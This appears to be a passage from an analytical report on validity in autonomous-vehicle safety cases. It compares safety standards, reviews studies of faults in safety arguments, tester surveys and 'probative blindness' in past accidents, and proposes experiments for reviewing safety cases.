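| UL 4600 | Safety performance indicators tied to claims | Thresholds for those indicators, which the developer sets | Hazard log | Changes in the environment and in how road users behave | Partial: public descriptions, mostly of the 2020 edition |
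| ISO 21448 | Hazards that exist even when nothing is broken | Zero-event formula, with no fixed confidence level | | Limits of sensors and software in use | Partial: published accounts |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Metrics, risk acceptance criteria, evidence for assumptions about injury risk | Calculation of collision rates | | Monitoring in service, management of changes | Partial: contents list and introduction |
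| ISO/PAS 8800 | Suitable safety requirements, data quality | | Design measures that control failures | Completeness of data | Partial: abstracts, one of them from a draft |
| SACE 1.1 | Validation of hazardous scenarios and safety requirements | Enough test cases for each requirement | Management of hazardous failures | Coverage of operating conditions, representative test environment | Partial: overview, contents list and verification stage |

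SACE covers external validity in more detail than the other three kinds. One of its eight stages defines the operating context, and another covers what happens when the system leaves it. Three of the verification stage's four questions about test coverage concern the range of conditions, scenarios and rare events.

The same stage includes a template for arguing that tests show a requirement has been met. The developer has to show that the system passed the tests, that there were enough of them, that the testers worked in a trustworthy way and that the test platform represented the real one. All of this could be true of the town shuttle's braking monitor even if, in every test, the driving software had stopped the shuttle before the monitor had to act. An argument could therefore satisfy the template and still lack internal validity, though a careful developer could deal with this elsewhere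 in the safety case. The stage also has no statistical rule for how many tests are enough.

### Construct and causal work under other names

The best evidence against the hypothesis is that safety engineers do a great deal of work on construct validity without calling it that. Under SACE, developers have to validate the hazardous scenarios, the concept of safe operation and the safety requirements. For the shuttle's braking monitor, this means asking whether meeting the requirement would keep people from being hurt, which is a question of construct validity. Asking it should reveal cases such as the child who runs out 4 metres ahead.

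This work has a gap at the top of the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, because the definition depends on ethics, how people perceive risk, and which risks they will accept for which benefits, so SACE takes the acceptance criteria as an input. This division of labour is reasonable, but a reviewer who checks only what SACE covers will not find out whether anyone defined safety well.

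Engineers also study causes. Loba and colleagues, drawing on work by Hawkins, say that the part of a safety case about risk should capture the direct causal chain by which the developer reduces that risk. Methods such as fault tree analysis trace an accident back to the failures that could produce it.

However, these methods explain how harm could happen, not why it didn't, which is often the question for internal validity. A fault tree for the town shuttle might list a blinded camera, a software error and worn brakes as possible causes of a collision, but it would not show that pedestrians were waiting for the attendant to nod. A developer can therefore analyse the causes of failure thoroughly and still attribute a good safety record to the wrong cause.

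### Faults in three real safety cases

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, reported one of the few studies to count faults in real safety cases. They found eight public safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two reviewers read each one independently, noted faulty reasoning and then agreed on a final list. The number of faults that both reviewers had noticed follows from the published totals:

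| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Noticed by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft with less vertical distance between them in Europe | Diagrams, 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | Text, 22 pages | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | Main diagrams, 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

(Reviewer A noted a third fault in the waste case, which both reviewers later accepted as sound reasoning.)

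Of the 45 faults, 24 involved evidence or conclusions that were irrelevant to the point at issue, and another ten involved ambiguous or misleading language. Many of these resemble failures of construct validity. In the case about vertical distance, for instance, four premises supported the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one was about validity. The other three were that someone had specified various parts of the training, so the case used "specified" as a substitute for "valid".

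The count makes these faults look more varied than they were, because 15 of them came from one inference that the safety case repeated. Counting that inference once leaves 31 faults, of which 20, still nearly two-thirds, are about relevance or language.

None of the 45 was a causal fallacy, although the reviewers drew on a textbook that includes causal fallacies. Greenwell and colleagues then left most such fallacies out of their own checklist of 33 because they thought safety arguments rarely try to establish causal relationships. They kept the error of inferring causation from correlation. Their reason for omitting the others is hard to reconcile with the view that a safety case should set out a causal chain. Words such as "prevents" and "mitigates" are causal, and a reviewer who does not expect causal claims may overlook them.

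The study by Greenwell and colleagues is evidence that construct problems remain in published safety cases, but it does not show how common they are. Its three cases were chosen for readability, so they are not a representative sample. Two were preliminary, and none concerned an autonomous system. The researchers examined the form of the arguments and did not assess whether the systems were safe.

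### What testers say they lack

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test automated driving systems or do research on testing them. They sent 5,200 emails, received 206 responses, kept 90 complete ones and added ten from a pilot. Research institutes employed 59 per cent of the participants. Only 13 per cent disagreed or strongly disagreed that their current testing met their requirements.

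Follow-up questions asked what was wrong with current testing. The most common complaints about testing in general were these:

| Complaint | Share of follow-up answers | Closest validity type |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variety in rare and extreme situations | 59% | External |
| Differences between simulation and the road | 51% | External |
| Testing criteria that are not comprehensive | 30% | Construct, and partly internal |
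| Weak defences against attacks | 26% | None in particular |

The percentages correspond to 73 answers, although Liao and colleagues say that 27 people took part in the follow-up. Some people may have answered several questions, so the percentages are not shares of the 100 participants.

One practitioner who complained about criteria raised the construct problem clearly, saying that a good metric is not the same as good driving because a system can achieve a low collision rate by braking hard so often that other vehicles run into it. Another answer concerned internal validity: testing a whole system produces a result easily, but it is hard to tell which part went wrong. Testers therefore do think about construct and internal validity, though they mention external validity more often.

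Liao and colleagues identified seven needs, none of which concerned sample size or statistical uncertainty. This counts against the hypothesis, under which conclusion validity should be among the subjects that receive the most attention.

The industry review in *From Research to Practice* began with 12 questions about testing automated driving, which four people at Volvo Cars proposed and five people then rated from 1 to 5. The top two questions, which each scored 4.4, concerned end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving actions. One was how this architecture affects testing, and the other was how to argue that testing is complete. The question about the credibility of simulation scored 4.2, and the one about reusing evidence after software updates scored 3.8.

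Most of the 12 questions are about coverage or whether results carry over, which are mainly matters of external validity. None is directly about whether the measured quantity represents safety, or how to establish what caused a good result. But the scores do not show a simple preference for external validity, since the question about covering the operational design domain and rare events tied for the lowest score, 2.8. With five raters, a one-point change by one rater moves the average by 0.2, so small differences mean little.

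The researchers searched for studies on the two top questions. They selected 17 of 1,389 papers, and 16 described ways to generate difficult test scenarios. These methods help find failures but do not show what passing the scenarios would mean. The remaining paper proposed using real driving data to cover more scenarios. The review discussed this method and then listed four unresolved questions, including how measures of coverage relate to safety assurance. That question concerns construct validity, which had come up only when the practitioners considered how they would use the method.

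The practitioners were also already doing some causal work. They had seen a system partly or completely miss pedestrians because of the colour of their clothing, and they were varying colour and appearance to study the effect. Changing one feature at a time like this is a good way to find out what a detector responds to.

### Probative blindness

Some safety activities give people far more confidence in a system's safety than is justified by the activities' power to reveal real problems. Rae and Alexander (2017) call this "probative blindness" in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. The term describes a particular use of a method rather than the method itself, so one hazard analysis can be informative and another blind.

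Rae and Alexander looked for three things: that someone carried out a specific activity, that people expected it to provide information about safety, and that it did not change what decision-makers believed. They also required a link to a cause of the accident. In the official reports on four accidents, they found 16 activities that met these conditions. They did not sort the activities by validity type, but several fit the types well:

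| Case | Activity | Why it could not reveal the problem, or did not | Closest validity type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 battery failures, 2013 | Scans of each new battery for debris and wrinkles | The scanner's resolution was too low to show them | Construct |
| Boeing 787 battery failures, 2013 | Driving a nail into a cell to see whether a short circuit would spread | The maker documented only one such test | Conclusion |
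| Deepwater Horizon blowout, 2010 | Pressure tests of the cement seal | The crew explained away bad results and changed the test until it seemed to pass | Conclusion and construct |
| Loss of the space shuttle Columbia, 2003 | Estimate, before an earlier flight, of the chance that foam would break off | Analysts left out known losses and counted flights without records as flights without losses | Conclusion and construct |
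| Deaths of insulation installers in Australia, 2009–2010 | Audits of the government programme | Auditors looked mainly for fraud, mostly in paperwork | Construct |

The Columbia estimate gave a 1 per cent chance of foam loss from the area in question. Accident investigators later estimated the chance at 10 per cent.

Past success weakened some of these activities. The maker of the 787's batteries had more than 14,000 similar cells in service, and none had overheated uncontrollably, so it expected its tests to find nothing. The space shuttle programme had flown 111 successful missions. Neither record showed why nothing had gone wrong, which is a question of internal validity.

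A test that cannot tell good systems from bad ones provides no information, however often a system passes it. Suppose 5 per cent of batteries are defective and a scan passes 99 per cent of all batteries, good and bad alike. Of the batteries that pass, 5 per cent are still defective. If a better scan catches 80 per cent of the defective batteries and still passes 99 per cent of the good ones, the share of defective batteries among those that pass falls to

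0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 1.1 per cent

Both scans would produce long lists of passes, and a safety case that reported only the number of passes would make them look similar.

This also exposes a weakness in the definition, because unchanged beliefs do not prove that a test was blind. A good test of a safe system also finds nothing and leaves everyone's beliefs much as they were. To judge a test, we need to know whether it would have found a problem if there had been one. Investigators can answer this after an accident because they know what the problem was, but a developer needs another way to answer it beforehand.

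One way to estimate how many problems reviewers miss is to plant known ones. The town shuttle's developer plans to have staff check 30,000 pedestrian encounters against camera footage for late recognition. It could mix in 50 clips in which recognition is known to be late, without telling the staff which they are. If the staff find only 30 of the 50, they are catching about 60 per cent of late recognitions. If they then find none in the 30,000 real encounters, the upper bound on the rate of late recognition would be about one in 6,000 instead of one in 10,000, before allowing for the uncertainty in the 60 per cent.

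Rae and Alexander suggest that blindness arises because many activities are meant both to find out whether a system is safe and to persuade others that it is. When a project's schedule assumes that every test will pass, an unfavourable result looks like a fault in the test. During Columbia's last flight, managers required engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous, rather than requiring proof that the shuttle could land safely. Shifting the focus from safety to compliance has a similar effect, because it is easier to show that staff carried out an activity than that the activity made anything safer.

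These explanations are plausible, but Rae and Alexander present them as cautious hypotheses. They studied only accidents, with hindsight, and not projects where the same pressures existed but the tests worked, so their cases cannot show how common probative blindness is.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Greenwell and colleagues found faulty arguments, and Rae and Alexander found safety work that failed to reveal danger. Neither study measured whether writing a safety case makes accidents less likely.

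It would be difficult to measure whether safety cases reduce accidents, and each of the four kinds of validity raises a problem. Accidents are rare, so comparing projects with and without safety cases would need a very large sample. Companies that write careful safety cases probably also employ careful engineers, who might have fewer accidents anyway. A researcher could score the quality of the documents instead, but a well-written safety case can describe a dangerous system. A result from nuclear power might not hold for robotaxis, whose software changes every few weeks.

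A more feasible study would measure what happens during the work, such as how many design changes engineers make because of problems they found while writing the safety case. This would show whether writing safety cases leads to design changes, though not whether those changes prevent accidents.

### How well the evidence supports the hypothesis

None of these studies counted doubts or faults by validity type, so the grades below depend on a judgement about which type each doubt or fault resembles.

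- *External validity* receives the most explicit attention. The guidance, the survey and the industry review agree on this, so the evidence is moderately strong.
- *Internal validity* probably receives too little attention when the result is a good one. The evidence is weak. It consists mainly of the missing question in the industry review, the decision by Greenwell and colleagues to leave out most causal fallacies, and the room that the SACE testing template leaves for crediting the wrong component.
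- *Construct validity* receives mixed attention. Engineers examine closely whether requirements address hazards. They appear to examine less closely whether a test score or an absence of incidents represents safety. The faults in real safety cases support this, but there are too few cases to say how general it is.
- *Conclusion validity* does not fit the hypothesis well. Researchers have developed its methods thoroughly, and mileage is prominent in public debate, but the testers in both studies hardly mentioned statistical uncertainty.

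The number of faults is also an imperfect measure of scrutiny. If construct faults are common in safety cases, the writers may have neglected them, or such faults may be easier to make. A direct test would take a sample of safety cases and compare the number of doubts the writers recorded about each type of validity with the number of faults of that type an independent panel found. A type of validity would be under-examined if the panel found many faults and the writers had recorded few doubts.

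### Does the typology add anything to a search for defeaters?

An assurance engineer could object that the four types of validity are unnecessary. They come from studies of cause and effect, while many claims in a safety case are about rates, proofs or compliance. Assurance engineers also already search for defeaters and have their own ways of classifying doubts. Loba and colleagues list uncertainty about inferences, about the scope and relevance of context, and about the relevance and validity of evidence. They propose a separate "soundness argument" in which the developer explains how it dealt with such uncertainty, for example through independent reviews and defeaters.

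Some faults also don't fit clearly into one of the four types. The argument in the safety case for European airspace was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. It left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. A reviewer could call this a failure of external validity, because the result for single regions does not extend to the combined system, or of construct validity, because "every region is safe" does not mean "the airspace is safe", but deciding between the two would waste time.

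An instruction to "look for any doubt" gives a reviewer no idea where to start. Greenwell's two reviewers both looked for faulty reasoning in the same documents, yet they had only eight of the 45 faults in common. Part of the difference arose because Reviewer A stopped recording a fault that kept recurring, but the airspace case does not seem to have had that problem. In that case, Reviewer B found eight faults, including four of the ten that Reviewer A found. If Reviewer B caught 40 per cent of all the faults, there were about 20 in total, and the two reviewers together may have missed about six. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and it assumes that all the faults were equally easy to notice and that the reviewers worked independently. Still, it suggests that an open search by capable people misses some faults.

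Reviewers could use four fixed questions, one for each kind of validity, to direct their search for doubts. A reviewer of the shuttle's braking proof might list a dozen doubts about the proof software and stop there. A reviewer who also had to answer a question about internal validity would consider whether the monitor makes any difference on the road. Once the reviewer has found a doubt, its label matters little, so the airspace fault would be useful under either heading.

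A checklist can also narrow what reviewers look for. Once they have written something under each of the four headings, they may feel finished and miss a problem such as a circular argument or a hazard that nobody listed. Reviewers using Greenwell's longer list of 33 fallacies would catch the circular argument, but that list would take more time to use and leaves out most causal errors.

Researchers could test whether the reply is right by planting faults in a safety case and giving it to two groups of reviewers, one looking for defeaters in general and the other also using the four questions. If the questions raised the chance of finding a given fault from 40 to 60 per cent, the experiment would need roughly 100 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement from that fault alone. Planting several faults would reduce the number of reviewers needed, but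 not in proportion, because a reviewer who notices one fault is more likely to notice another. The researchers should also record how long each group takes and how many false alarms it raises, since the questions would be of little use if reviewers could find as many extra faults by reading for longer.
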